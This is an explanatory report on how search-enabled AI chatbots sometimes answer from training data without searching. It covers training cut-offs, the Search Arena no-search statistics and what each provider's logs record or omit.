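# When search-enabled AI models answer without searching, and what their logs show

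## How a search-enabled model answers a question

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, fragment by fragment, what should come next. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built around such models. Most of these products now also have a web search tool, which the model can use to retrieve current web pages before it answers. The model can also answer without using the tool, and for many answers the records supplied by the provider show no search. Those records may be incomplete, so it can be hard to establish where such an answer came from.

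### What a model knows without looking anything up

Training stores many facts in a model's weights, along with grammar and style. Researchers use the term parametric knowledge for what a model can state from its weights alone, without looking anything up. Answering from parametric knowledge is called recall. The facts are not stored as separate entries that an engineer could open and correct. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, note that training a finished model on new material can damage what it learned before, so developers release each model with a fixed limit to its knowledge and rarely make major updates.

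A model's parametric knowledge ends at its training cut-off, the date after which, according to the developer, the training data covers no events. The cut-off is always some time before the present. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a specification page from the company that makes the Claude models, gives June 2026 as the cut-off of a model released on September 1, 2026, and September 2027 as the earliest the model could be retired. By then, even its most recent parametric knowledge will be more than a year old.

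A model's knowledge can also become less reliable well before its stated cut-off date. Pęzik and colleagues used a language model to draft about 8,400 questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025. They checked the drafts by hand, kept 1,713 whose answers nobody could have known before the event, and used the same language model to score each tested model's answers from 0 to 2. They then looked for dates at which the average score fell abruptly. Anthropic gave January 2025 as the cut-off of Claude Sonnet 4, but the model's score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, and then to 0.05 in December 2024. Some of the first drop may be due to the model declining more questions from then on. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had a declared cut-off of July 2024, but its score fell in September 2023. Past that point it declined only about a third of the questions and attempted the rest, mostly without success.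 Asking a model for its own cut-off is also unreliable, as GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021.

A model's outdated answers can be as fluent and confident as its correct ones, as Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*. In one example, Llama-2, which has a cut-off of September 2022, named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024. Wolf held the office at the cut-off, but Josh Shapiro held it in 2024. Unlike an invented answer, this one had once been true, but a reader could not detect either kind of error from the wording. Across six models with cut-offs between 2022 and 2024, Elbadry and colleagues found that standard measures of a model's uncertainty, consistency or correctness were about as good as chance at identifying facts that had changed since the cut-off.

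The problem also affects facts far more prominent than a state governorship. The software developer Simon Willison reports that Anthropic's instructions to Claude 4.6 included a line saying that Donald Trump was president and had taken office in January 2025. Willison explains that the model would deny this without the line, because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election and its knowledge ended too early to correct the mistake. Yet Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says the training data for the Opus and Sonnet versions of Claude 4.6 ends in August 2025, seven months after the inauguration. Presumably the last months of data had too little influence on the model to outweigh years of older text.

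### One question, asked twice

Suppose Adler ran company X from 2021 until September 2026, when Brandt took over. In December 2026, a user asks a chatbot, "Who is the current head of company X?" The model's training data end in May 2026, so this is a post-cut-off question, one whose correct answer depends on events after the training cut-off. Neither the user nor the model could tell that from the wording.

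The provider, or the developer of an app built on the model, adds harness instructions before the user's question. These are standing instructions on how the model should behave, including when to search. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains one such set, dated November 9, which gives the end of May 2026 as the model's reliable knowledge cut-off. For questions about current officeholders, like ours, Claude is to give its latest information from before the cut-off, note that this may be out of date and point the user to web search. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, however, the published texts apply to some chats with search switched off. The company does not publish the versions it uses when search is on, so outsiders cannot read the rule that would apply here.

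Harness instructions can include news as well as rules. Claude Opus 5 can read in the same text that Anthropic suspended access to two other models on June 12, 2026 and restored it on July 1, both after the cut-off. A model with these instructions can therefore answer a question about the suspension correctly without searching, even though it didn't learn of the suspension in training.

After reading the instructions and the question, the model writes either the beginning of an answer or a search call, which is a short structured request that names the search tool and gives a query. The provider's software carries out the search call. In this report, saying that the model "decides" whether to search is shorthand for its writing one or the other. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Web search tool*, Claude searches for information such as facts about people and organisations that might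 have changed, and answers directly when asked about things like established facts and mathematics. Who heads a company is a fact that might have changed.

In the first run, the model makes a search call, but it seldom passes on the user's own words. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations donated by users of four chatbots. Nearly 80% of the users' prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all of the models' queries had fewer than 10 to 15. The models also tended to write several queries per prompt, with medians ranging from two for Claude to four for xAI's Grok. Later queries can build on earlier results. In an example from OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a user asks about cancer drugs that target a certain protein. ChatGPT first searches for drug development in general and then, after seeing the results,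 for one named compound. For company X, the model might begin with "company X CEO 2026", find Brandt's name, and search again for the date of the appointment.

The provider's software adds the text of the search results to the model's input, next to the question. Fetching outside text or data and placing it in the model's input before it answers is called retrieval. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so they contain no more information about Brandt if another user asks the same question a minute later. With the results in its input, the model writes, "Brandt is the chief executive of company X, having succeeded Adler in September 2026," followed by a link to a press release.

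A model's output varies somewhat from one attempt to the next, and in the second run it answers without searching: "Adler is the chief executive of company X, having taken over in 2021." The sentence is structured like the first and sounds just as confident. A model that followed instructions like those for Claude Opus 5 would add a warning about its training cut-off, but without that warning, the reader has little basis for telling the two answers apart.

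The missing link is only weak evidence that the model didn't search. OpenAI tells users only that answers based on a search "may include citations", so an answer can draw on retrieved pages without citing them. An answer can also include a link when the model hasn't searched, because a model can write out a web address it remembers from training. Whether the answer is true doesn't show how the model got it either. If Adler had kept the job, both runs could have produced the same sentence, and the one from memory would have been right by luck.

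### When the model has a choice

The process described so far is optional search, in which the model decides whether to search. OpenAI offers this to developers in its Responses API, which it recommends for new software that uses web search. Google describes the same arrangement for Gemini, where the model determines whether a search could improve the answer. Models differ widely in how often they search. When Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models released in 2026, GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825.

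Under forced search, the model cannot choose whether to search. For example, OpenAI's search model in Chat Completions, the company's older interface, always retrieves information from the web before it replies. An earlier Google system used a single setting for both forced and optional search. It scored each prompt and searched if the score reached a threshold set by the developer, so a threshold of zero meant a search every time. The response included the score, so developers could see how close the decision had been. Google's and OpenAI's documentation for their search tools lists no comparable score for current models.

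Search can also be disabled. Claude users can turn it off in a conversation or in their settings. Administrators of a company's ChatGPT workspace can deny it to particular roles, and OpenAI says that one role with search set to "off" overrides any other role that allows it. An employee's ChatGPT may therefore be unable to search, even though the product supports it.

How to interpret a record that shows no search depends on which of these settings applied. If search was off, an empty record is expected, and the answer came from parametric knowledge or from text already in the conversation. If search was forced, and the provider's description is accurate, the model could not have chosen to answer from memory, so an empty record suggests that something is missing. If search was optional, as it usually is in consumer chatbots, the model may have chosen to answer from memory or the record may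 be incomplete.

A search call can also fail. Anthropic lets developers cap the number of searches, and a call beyond the cap returns an error, though the request as a whole still counts as a success. The model may then answer from memory. The record of such an answer shows an attempted search but no pages, which distinguishes it from an answer the model gave without trying to search.

### Pages retrieved, logged and cited

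The disclosed log consists of the records that a provider returns to a developer, or lets a user export, about the queries, pages and citations behind an answer. It may be incomplete, and three different counts of pages are easy to confuse.

Suppose that in the first run, the model's searches placed text from ten pages in its input, the provider's log lists six of them, and the answer links to three. Only the provider can know about all ten. If the log includes all three linked pages, a researcher using it would conclude that the model read three pages without crediting them, when the true number is seven. If one of the links instead leads to a page that the log omits, the researcher would count it as an ungrounded citation, which is a link in the answer that does not appear among the pages in the disclosed log. The researcher could not distinguish it from an address that the model remembered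 or made up, even though the page's text was in the model's input.

Providers differ in which of these counts they disclose. None of the three counts shows what the answer is based on, because a model can have the press release about Brandt in its input and still write "Adler".

In a smaller example, the model retrieves two pages, but the log lists none and the answer cites none. This still counts as a no-search answer because the disclosed log shows no searches or page visits. The log would be identical to that of the second run, in which the model looked nothing up.

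An empty log may therefore indicate recall, meaning that the model made no search call and answered from its weights, perhaps with help from facts in its harness instructions. This is unremarkable for a question about the boiling point of water, but an answer about who heads company X is then at best as current as the training data.

Another explanation is undisclosed retrieval, which took place but does not appear in the disclosed log. This can happen without bad faith. For instance, Anthropic's search tool has a setting that drops certain completed searches from the response, for developers who don't need the raw results. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the source of the best-known figures on no-search answers, allows for both explanations: the models may have relied on their training data, or the logs may not show their searches accurately.

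The remaining possibility is that the log is faulty or someone misread it. A log can lose entries or end up attached to the wrong conversation, and a researcher's script can look in the wrong place. OpenAI warns that its record of a search will "usually (but not always)" include the queries. A script that took zero queries to mean no search would therefore misclassify some real searches, even though the log contained the search call. Strauss and colleagues had this sort of problem with their data, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They found errors and inconsistencies in its ready-made variables and rebuilt all of them from the raw logs.

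## How often logs show no search

Strauss and colleagues examined 13,929 answers that search-enabled models gave in March and April 2025, and found no web page in the log for 15.6% of them. The rate was 34% for Google's Gemini models, 24% for OpenAI's GPT-4o models and 2% for the Sonar models of Perplexity, an AI search company. They published a peer-reviewed version in the journal *Data & Policy* in 2026, with the Gemini and GPT-4o figures unchanged. Interpreting these rates requires knowing what users asked, what the providers put in the logs and how the researchers counted.

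### Where the conversations came from

The answers come from Search Arena, a website that sends a user's question to two search-enabled models and shows their answers side by side without the models' names. The user can vote for one answer, declare a tie or mark both as bad. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues launched the site on March 18, 2025, as a tab within Chatbot Arena, an older site for comparing chatbots, and describe it in *Search Arena* (2025). By May 8 they had collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from 11,650 users in 136 countries. Of the prompts, 58.3% were in English, 11.8% in Russian and 7.0% in Chinese. More than a fifth of the conversations went beyond a single question and answer.

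Strauss and colleagues used an earlier, smaller release. Arena, which runs the site and was then called LMArena, had collected over 11,000 votes by mid-April. It kept about 7,000 of the comparisons people had voted on, all from after it had agreed with the providers on how to display their citations. Every comparison in this release has a vote, compared with about half in the full release. People who vote may ask different things from people who don't, so the prompts are not a random sample even of what Search Arena's users asked.

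The release covers 11 model variants. Four are versions of GPT-4o: a small model, the standard one, one set to take in more web content, and one that also receives the user's country. Five are from Perplexity, including some that reason at length before answering and some that take in more web content. The other two, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had Google Search enabled. The site accessed all of them through the providers' developer APIs. Miroyan and colleagues point out that OpenAI's search API differs from the search feature in ChatGPT, so the 24% figure does not apply to ChatGPT.

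Each prompt went to two of the 11 variants. Users could not see which models they were talking to, so they could not send easy questions to one and news questions to another. It is therefore unlikely that Gemini's rate is high merely because people asked it simpler questions. The three families answered overlapping but not identical sets of prompts, because no prompt went to all 11 variants and the site used some about twice as often as others. But with thousands of answers per family, chance differences between the sets could hardly produce a gap as wide as the one between 2% and 34%.

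### From raw logs to counts

Strauss and colleagues rebuilt the dataset's variables partly because its citation variable did not properly separate the pages in a search log from the pages an answer cited. For each answer, they took the web addresses in the raw search log, cut off additions such as tracking codes and removed duplicates. They called the remaining pages "relevant sites visited" because they assumed the provider had already filtered out irrelevant ones.

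An address in a search log does not prove that the model received the page's full text, so "visited" may overstate what happened. An answer counted as having no visits whenever the log listed no pages, even if the model had made a search call. The counts may therefore slightly overstate how often models answered without searching.

Strauss and colleagues applied a stricter rule to citations, counting a link or numbered reference only if it matched a page in the log. They discarded numbered references that led nowhere, as well as ungrounded citations, which made up 7% of GPT-4o's links. They also dropped about 70 of the original 14,000 answers because the search record did not match the conversation or because they had tried and failed to assign a topic.

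| Model family | Answers | No page in log | No citation | Page in log, but no citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5,272 | 1,242 (24%) | 1,309 (25%) | 67 |
| Gemini | 2,394 | 817 (34%) | 2,198 (92%) | 1,381 |
| Sonar | 6,263 | 120 (2%) | 663 (11%) | 543 |
| All | 13,929 | 2,179 (15.6%) | 4,170 (30%) | 1,991 |

The last column is calculated by subtraction. A link counted as a citation only if it matched a logged page, so an answer with an empty log had no citations, even if it contained links.

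The overall rate of 15.6% depends on this mix of models. Sonar gave 45% of the answers and hardly ever had an empty log. Without Sonar, the rate would be 27%.

For GPT-4o, the number of answers without a logged page is nearly the same as the number without a citation. Of the 4,030 answers with at least one logged page, all but 67 cited something, and the median answer had two logged pages and two citations. We would expect these numbers if the log listed only the pages that the answer cited. In that case, a model that read ten pages and linked to none would have an empty log, and the 24% would be the share of answers without links, not the share without searches. But we would also expect the same numbers if the model cited everything it read. Strauss and colleagues think selective logging is more likely, partly because OpenAI's own search interface showed far more page visits when they tried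 it, though they describe that testing as limited.

Gemini's logs listed pages for 1,577 answers, and 88% of those answers cited none of the listed pages. Pages evidently entered the log whether or not the answer linked to them, so an empty log is better evidence of a missing search for Gemini than for GPT-4o. It is not proof, since Google could have left some searches out of the logs.

The finding that 92% of Gemini's answers had no citations is harder to accept. Arena analysed the same release and found that OpenAI's models cited the fewest sources, at 2 to 2.5 per answer, so Gemini's average was higher. If only 8% of Gemini's answers had citations, each of those would need about 25 or more to reach that average. Arena was probably counting logged pages rather than citations. In its analysis, one Sonar variant cited two to three times as many sources as Gemini, which is close to the ratio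 in the logs, where the median was ten pages for Sonar and four for Gemini. Alternatively, the rebuilt counts may have missed citations in Gemini's format. The 34% figure depends only on the list of pages in the log, so this disagreement does not affect it directly.

Strauss and colleagues were less interested in empty logs than in what they call the attribution gap, the number of pages in the log minus the number cited. They estimated it with a hurdle model, a statistical method for data with many zeros. It first estimates the probability that an answer has any gap at all, and then the size of the gap where there is one:

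expected gap = P(gap > 0) × average gap when there is one

For a question about current affairs or general facts, with an answer of median length, the probability of a gap was 10.5% for GPT-4o, 70.3% for Gemini and 99.3% for Sonar. The expected gap was 0.18 pages for GPT-4o, 3.04 for Gemini and 3.12 for Sonar.

For each pair of models answering the same prompt, Strauss and colleagues also compared the difference in pages logged with the difference in pages cited. Each extra logged page came with between 0.19 and 0.45 extra citations, depending on the variant. The lowest and highest figures both came from Sonar models, and variants from the same provider differed more than the providers' averages did. Strauss and colleagues conclude that crediting sources is a design choice. The differences between variants are also a reason for caution about the no-search rates, which the paper reports only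 by family. Gemini's 34% could be an average of two quite different rates for 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro.

### Is a no-search answer exploitation?

Strauss and colleagues call all of this exploitation of the web, including the answers for which the models apparently read nothing. They borrow the term from the classical economists, who held that an owner exploits workers by keeping the difference between what their labour costs and the value it adds. They argue that web pages are also an input, and that an AI system exploits them when it uses relevant content without crediting the source.

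The paper argues that an answer can exploit even pages the model didn't retrieve. The model learned from other people's writing in training, so an answer from memory still uses their work, but without a link. The paper calls this "exploitation through pre-training reliance". In a post accompanying the paper, Strauss and colleagues also argue that publishers have long let Google's software read their pages in return for visitors, but a chatbot that answers from memory doesn't send any. They quote the economist Joan Robinson, who thought being exploited by capitalists was better than not being exploited at all, and they see Gemini's no-search answers as that kind of exclusion.

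The argument from training applies to every answer from a language model, including answers that follow a search and cite ten pages, because they all draw on training data. It is therefore not an objection to no-search answers in particular. The argument from traffic is, but only where the user would otherwise have had a reason to visit somebody's page.

The word also fits poorly with the study's measure. An answer with no logged pages and no citations has an attribution gap of zero, the same as an answer that cites every page it used. By that measure, 39% of all answers had perfect attribution, but about two in five of those had an empty log. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge this problem for Gemini, saying that a gap of zero still tends to signal exploitation. In their post, they state as fact that Gemini answered from its training data in 34% of conversations, whereas in the paper they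 leave open the possibility that the logs are incomplete.

Many Search Arena prompts gave a model little reason to search. The first few conversations in a copy of the full release on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, include the prompts "Test" and "what models are you?" Two Sonar models took the second as a question about fashion models, presumably because they had searched for the words. No publisher lost a reader when a model answered such a prompt from memory, and the user might have been better off.

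Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to sort the prompts in the full release by what the user wanted. Only 19.3% were factual lookups. The rest included requests for analysis, recommendations, creative writing and text editing. The 19.3% figure doesn't measure how many prompts needed a search. One of their examples of a factual lookup is "Who invented lambda calculus?", which a model can safely answer from memory. A request for the best laptop under $1,500 counts as a recommendation, but a good answer depends on this month's prices.

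A more useful estimate comes from their comparisons with other collections of prompts, for which a language model checked samples of 100. It classified 35% of the Search Arena prompts as requests for recent or real-time information. Under a broader description, which covered any request for current facts about real people, products or events, the share was 61%. If the 61% figure holds generally, 39% of prompts were not requests for current facts, which is more than Gemini's no-search rate. Gemini could therefore have skipped searches only for prompts that didn't need them, but the published counts are not enough to tell whether it did.

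Miroyan and colleagues also tested how much the lack of search matters to users. They added a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without search to the site and collected 315 comparisons with search-enabled models. Users preferred the search-enabled answer in 40% of them, the answer without search in 29%, and neither in 31%. The preference for search was clearest for factual lookups. The test probably understates the value of search, since many of the search-enabled models were weaker than Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest on the site.

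Votes are also a poor measure of accuracy. In a separate analysis of about 800 conversations, citations unrelated to the claim beside them were associated with winning votes almost as strongly as citations that supported it. A user who asks about the news and gets a confident, outdated answer may well vote for it.

It is therefore reasonable to call some no-search answers "exploitation", but odd to call many others that. To find out how many fit the term, someone would have to sort the logs that show no search by whether the prompt needed current information.

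### Current affairs and newer models

Strauss and colleagues sorted the prompts into 12 topics, one of which was current affairs and factual information, but neither the paper nor its appendix gives a no-search rate for any topic. The closest figures are for answers without citations, which made up 33% of answers in software engineering, 40% in games and creative writing and 43.6% in education, compared with 30% overall. The data and code are public, so other researchers could work out the missing rates.

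The hurdle model predicts an attribution gap in 70.3% of Gemini's median-length answers on current affairs and general facts. An answer can have a gap only if its log lists a page, so at most about 30% of these answers had an empty log. The true share is probably not far lower, because Gemini rarely cited the pages it had. If it cited pages as rarely on this topic as on others, the share was between 20% and 30%, somewhat below its overall rate of 34%. This estimate is rough, because the model assumes that a change of topic shifts the odds of a gap equally for all three families. The topic also includes facts that never change. Still, the estimate suggests that some of Gemini's empty logs came from factual questions, not just from poems and test messages.

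Newer models have superseded all 11 variants. King, Miroyan and Wu's *Search Arena & What We’re Learning About Human Preference* lists xAI's Grok 4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 among later additions to the site. By January 29, 2026, Arena (2026) had recorded 183,043 votes on 19 models. Arena doesn't seem to have released the conversations behind most of those votes. The organisation's list of its datasets, *SearchArena* (LMArena, 2025), contains only the two releases from spring 2025.

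No one appears to have counted no-search answers in newer Search Arena conversations. Researchers have mostly used even the larger of the two public releases for other purposes. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, used it to study which news outlets the models prefer, based on 366,087 citations in about 65,000 responses. Responses without citations contribute nothing to such an analysis. The widely differing search rates that Amani and colleagues found are a better guide to 2026 models than anything from spring 2025.

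*Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat of the study, though it reused only Search Arena's prompts, not its conversations. The researchers put 80 of the prompts, half in English and half in Chinese, to ChatGPT between March and July 2026. They planned 20 runs per prompt on each of four versions, from 5.2 to 5.5, but OpenAI retired two of the versions before they could finish. Because they were studying citations, they left out the kinds of prompt that a model would answer from parametric knowledge. Those prompts are the most likely to produce a no-search answer, so the results can't be used to estimate a new overall rate.

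A log without search queries doesn't necessarily mean that the model didn't search. For GPT-5.3, the queries were missing from 261 of 1,600 runs, or 16%, and Jiang and colleagues treat them as unavailable rather than counting those runs as having no search. For GPT-5.5, they could see the queries in all 1,600 runs. A researcher who counted every run with missing queries as a run without a search would have reported that the no-search rate fell from 16% to zero between the two versions.

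## What providers' logs record and leave out

Whether a log can show that a model searched depends on the provider and often on which of its interfaces a developer uses. According to documentation current in late 2026, some logs record the search itself. Others record only the links in the answer, so they omit any search whose results the answer doesn't link to. OpenAI and Google do not return the text of the web pages that entered the model's input, and Anthropic returns most of it in encrypted form.

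### OpenAI's two search routes

OpenAI's Responses API is an interface through which a developer's program exchanges messages with a model. The model can choose whether to search unless the developer requires it to. Each use of the search tool adds a `web_search_call` item to the response. The item has a status, such as "completed" or "failed", and one of three actions: `search` searches the web, `open_page` opens a particular page, and `find_in_page` looks for text within a page. OpenAI supports the last two only in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

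On this route, a completed `web_search_call` is the best evidence that the model used the web. The details inside it are less dependable, since OpenAI says only that the queries are "usually" included. *Create a model response*, OpenAI's technical reference for the API, lists a search's queries and sources as optional, and the address of an opened page can be empty. A user of OpenAI's developer forum reported in *Responses API* that five of ten search items had no query, though such items listed sources.

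OpenAI's logs can record web pages in two places, the citations and the `sources` list. Citations are annotations on the text of the answer, and each gives a page's address, its title and the position of the link. The `sources` list is usually longer, and OpenAI describes it as the complete list of addresses the model consulted. The API returns this list only if the developer's request includes a particular option. Without that option, a page that the search returned but the answer didn't cite may not appear anywhere in the log.

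Chat Completions, the older interface, which forces a search, does not return a `web_search_call`. The response contains only the text and its citations, and developers cannot get the complete list of sources. An answer without links therefore leaves no record of a search, even though OpenAI says retrieval took place. Missing links would mean little in the Responses API, because the developer could check for a `web_search_call` instead.

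In spring 2025, 24% of GPT-4o's answers had no logged page. OpenAI names `gpt-4o-search-preview` and a smaller version as its earlier search models for Chat Completions, and it now says that search through Chat Completions always retrieves something. If Search Arena used those models, and if they always retrieved something too, then the model searched for all of those answers. OpenAI set July 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for both models, so researchers can no longer check this by running them again.

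### Google and Anthropic

Google records searches in two formats. The first is `groundingMetadata`, named for "grounding", Google's term for basing an answer on retrieved material. It contains the queries, a list of pages, and a set of "supports" that link passages of the answer to pages on the list. Google Cloud's *GroundingMetadata* says that the entry for a web page gives the page's address, title and domain, but none of its text. Up to Gemini 2.0, the record also included a score from 0 to 1 for confidence that a page supported a passage. That field has been empty since Gemini 2.5.

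Because the supports are separate from the answer, a developer has to turn them into visible links. In an example from Google, the page addresses are also redirects through a Google domain rather than the news sites' own addresses. A researcher who looked for ordinary links in the text, or for exact address matches, could easily miss Gemini's citations. This may partly explain why Strauss and colleagues found no citations in 92% of its answers.

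Some Gemini answers have no metadata. Google gives "low source relevance" as one reason, and says that in such cases the answer is not grounded. It doesn't say whether the model has searched by then, but sources presumably have to be retrieved before they can be judged irrelevant. So Gemini may search, find nothing useful and answer from memory, leaving an empty log. Some of the 34% of Gemini answers without a logged page could be such failed searches, though no published figure shows how many.

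The second format, which Google illustrates with Gemini 3.8 Flash, presents the response as a series of steps. A `google_search_call` step contains the queries. Despite its name, the `google_search_result` step that follows contains only search suggestions for the developer to display. Pages appear only as citations. In Google's example, the model searches for the winner of the 2024 European football championship and cites two pages, and the log does not list any others it may have retrieved. This format clearly records the search in its own steps, but a researcher could not use it to repeat Strauss and colleagues' comparison of pages logged and pages cited.

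By default, Anthropic's log is the most detailed of the three. It records each search in two blocks. The `server_tool_use` block contains the query, and the `web_search_tool_result` block contains the address, title and last update of every result. A separate counter gives the number of searches. Anthropic notes that a search with no matches returns an empty list rather than an error, so someone who counted only the pages returned would conclude that no search took place, even though the query is in the log.

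The response also includes the text of the results, but Anthropic encrypts it, and the developer must send it back unchanged to continue the conversation. The developer can read at most 150 characters of each cited passage, about one long sentence.

Even a full list of results can be misleading about what the model read. With newer versions of the tool, Claude can write a short program that filters the results and then read the program's output instead of the results, so a page can be in the log although none of its text reached the model's input. The setting that drops searches from the response also applies to searches run this way. When it is on, a script that looks for search blocks would miss these searches, but the counter should still include them because Anthropic charges for each search.

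### xAI and Perplexity

xAI separates attempts from successes. In the company's own software library, `tool_calls` lists every call the model attempted, including calls that failed because a page no longer existed. Another field, `server_side_tool_usage`, counts only the calls that returned something meaningful. There is also a list of all the sources the model encountered, whether or not the answer used them, and xAI's *Citations* says that the API always returns it by default. Links in the text are a separate matter. They are on by default in xAI's Responses API and off in its Python library, and even when they are on, the model may not include any.

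Searches of the social network X are easy to overlook. According to xAI's *Tool Usage Details*, its Responses API logs a web search as a `web_search_call`, the same name OpenAI uses, but logs a search of X as a `custom_tool_call`. If a user asks Grok what a minister posted this morning and the model searches only X, a script written for OpenAI's format would record that the model answered without searching.

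xAI's pages disagree about whether developers can see the text that a search returned. *Tool Usage Details* says that the API does not return the output of its tools. xAI's *Streaming & Synchronous Requests*, last updated on the same day in October 2026, says that the API leaves the output out by default because it can be large, but that developers can ask for it. Even then, the option for web search in the Responses API has the same name as OpenAI's option for the list of sources, so it may return addresses and no text.

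The available descriptions of Perplexity's logs come from people who build on its models. *Display Perplexity Sonar citations in responses*, a user's post on the forum of the app platform Pickaxe, describes two lists that accompany each answer, `citations` and `search_results`. *Perplexity Provider*, a guide to the AI SDK software library, adds a count of search queries. Sonar models may not search every time, either. Example code from LlamaIndex, which makes another library, turns on an option that has Perplexity's API classify whether a prompt needs a search. With that option on, an empty log could mean that the model answered from memory.

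| Provider and route | Shows that a search ran? | Queries? | All pages consulted? | Text the model read? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Responses | Yes | Usually | On request | No |
| OpenAI, Chat Completions | No separate record, but OpenAI says it always retrieves | No | Cited pages only | No |
| Google, `groundingMetadata` | Yes, if Google returns the metadata | Yes | A list of pages, not described as complete | No |
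| Google, newer format | Yes | Yes | Cited pages only | No |
| Anthropic | Yes, unless the developer drops the record | Yes, with the same exception | All results, with the same exception | Encrypted, apart from short cited passages |
| xAI | Yes | Yes, in the list of attempted calls | Yes, by default | Not by default; xAI's pages disagree on whether developers can request it |
| Perplexity (second-hand) | Yes, as a count of queries | Number only | Two lists, completeness unclear | Unclear |

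A developer can check parts of the log against the bill. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches, and Google charges $14 per 1,000 queries for Gemini 3 and later models, after a free monthly allowance. A charge for a search that isn't in the log would be good evidence of a gap in the log. A missing charge is weaker evidence that the model didn't search, because Anthropic and xAI don't bill for failed searches, and Google bills for Gemini 2.5 and older models by the prompt. Only the account holder can see the bill, so most researchers working with other people's conversations can't make this check.

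### Retrieval that a list of addresses can miss

Even with every option switched on, a developer mostly gets a list of web addresses. Outside information can reach a model by several routes that this list omits or shows only in part. Providers document most of these routes, but in some cases they document only the first part, and the rest is a possibility.

**Trimmed page lists (documented).** OpenAI's citations leave out pages that the model consulted, and Google's newer format has no place for uncited ones. When a developer gives Gemini specific addresses to read, the response lists the pages it fetched separately, under `url_context_metadata`, according to Google Cloud's *URL context*. A script that reads only the search record will miss them. A provider might also shorten a list it describes as complete, but this is undocumented, and outsiders have nothing to compare such a list with.

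**Data feeds (documented).** OpenAI's models can use live feeds, which appear in the `sources` list as `oai-sports`, `oai-weather` and `oai-finance`. Developers may see no sign of these feeds unless they request that list, and may overlook them even then because the technical reference describes every source as a web address. In Google's example of a grounded answer about Chicago's weekend weather, Gemini takes the temperatures from an entry called "Weather information for locality: Chicago", whose address is a Google search for the city's weather. The same link will show a different forecast a week later.

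**Cached and indexed pages (documented in part).** A search tool can read copies of pages that the provider saved earlier. In the Responses API, developers can restrict searches to these copies, but an older version of the tool ignores the setting and searches the live web. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide to the company's interface for agents, describes the same choice between "live" and "cached". PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports from Google's documentation that Google's tool for reading given addresses tries a stored copy first and fetches the live page only if there is none.

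A cached search still retrieves a page, which may be much newer than the model's training cut-off. But the `web_search_call` item has no field for whether the page was a saved copy or for the copy's date. If the model reads a saved August announcement about company X, it will name Adler as chief executive and cite a real page, but the website will have no record of a visit at the time of the question. A lookup in a provider's index might also leave no search call in the log. OpenAI's documentation neither describes such a lookup nor rules it out.

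**Text inserted by the application (documented).** A developer can run a search with another company's search engine and paste the results into the model's input. Anthropic has a block for this, `search_result`, in which the application supplies the source, title and text. Anthropic's sample code puts these blocks directly into the user's message. The model can then cite the pages even though the provider's search tool never ran and its log is correctly empty. The model's full input shows what happened, but the user's question and the answer alone do not.

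**Results carried over from earlier turns (documented).** Suppose a user asks who heads company X, and the model searches and finds that it is Brandt. The user then asks, "When did Brandt start?" The model can answer from the pages it already has, in which case the log for the second answer shows no search. Anthropic decrypts the earlier results and restores them to Claude's input for each later request, and OpenAI adds the items of a stored conversation before each new request.

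This could have affected the Search Arena figures, because many of the conversations had several turns and Strauss and colleagues counted each answer separately. Even if the site didn't pass earlier search results back to the model, a follow-up question would normally come with the previous answer, including any facts the model had found. Some of the answers they counted as no-search may therefore have depended on a search one turn earlier.

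**Saved user memory (documented only for search queries).** ChatGPT can save facts about a user and use them in later conversations. In OpenAI's example, a user whom ChatGPT remembers as a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, and ChatGPT may search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". Memory changes only the wording of that search. It could also supply an answer without a search. If a user mentioned in October that Brandt had taken over company X, and ChatGPT saved it, the model could name Brandt in December without searching and without having learned the name in training. OpenAI's example doesn't show that this happens.

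### What a ChatGPT user sees

A developer who uses the Responses API can look for a `web_search_call` and request the sources, while a ChatGPT user has the answer, any links in it and a panel of sources. The panel has become harder to find. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* (August 2026) reported that the "Sources" button under an answer had sometimes moved into a three-dot menu.

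Some organisations' ChatGPT accounts search only saved pages. According to OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, users may not see a label saying so, and the results may not include the date OpenAI saved a page. OpenAI advises against relying on this kind of search for "audit-grade evidence" of what a page said at a given moment. An employee who asks about company X could therefore get an answer based on a real search, with a link, and have no way of knowing that the saved copy was months old.

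If an answer has no links, a user can often try again with search. The new answer may be better, but it doesn't show where the first one came from.

In apps that other companies build on these models, the developer decides what users see, within the provider's rules. OpenAI requires developers who display web results to include prominent, clickable citations. Google requires them to show its search suggestions, which contain the model's queries, so users of an app built on Gemini should be able to see what the model searched for. According to the forum post, Pickaxe users saw markers such as "[1]" in the text but not Perplexity's lists of sources.

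## Telling recall from undisclosed retrieval

An empty log is consistent with both recall and undisclosed retrieval, so telling them apart requires other evidence. Some tests can be run on an old saved answer. Most require asking the model new questions, which shows how the system behaves under test but not what it did in an earlier conversation.

### Asking for a fact the model could not have learned

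The most direct test is to ask about an event after the training cut-off, where the answer is too specific to guess. If the model gets it right, the information almost certainly reached it after training. "Who heads company X?" is a poor question, because newspapers may have named the new head, Brandt, as the likely successor before the cut-off. It would be much better to ask exactly how many shares were voted in favour of Brandt's appointment.

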